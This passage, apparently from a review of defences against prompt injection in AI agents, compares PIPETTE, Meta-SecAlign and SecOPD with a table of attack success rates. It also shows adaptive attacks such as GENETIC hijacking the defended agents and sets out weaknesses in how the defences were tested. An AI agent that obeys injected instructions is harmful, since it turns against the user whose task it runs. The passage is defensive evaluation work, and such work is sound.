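The choice of test attack matters as much as the choice of training attacks. He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with two other trained defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, using five prewritten attacks on 420 tasks and the two adaptive attacks on the 40 hard ones. The table gives attack success rates:

| Agent | Defence | Prewritten attacks, average | TAP | GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
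| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good against prewritten attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, but GENETIC hijacked the SecOPD agent on 12 of the 40 tasks and the PIPETTE agent on two. PIPETTE also lowered the share of user tasks the agent completed under GENETIC, from 97.5% without a defense to 90.0%.

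Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that attackers who adapt to a defence often succeed much more often than its published results suggest. Evaluators therefore need to test a defence with attackers who know how it works and can learn from failed attempts. They should also report how many attempts the attacker made. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 250 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

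PIPETTE's results are encouraging by this standard, but the tests could have been harder. TAP and GENETIC learned from the agent's responses, but He and colleagues gave them no information about the defence, and a small model with four billion weights wrote the injections. The training tasks also shared some tools and attack goals with the AgentDojo tasks. PIPETTE collected its training attacks only against the undefended agent, so it may have missed weaknesses that appeared during training.
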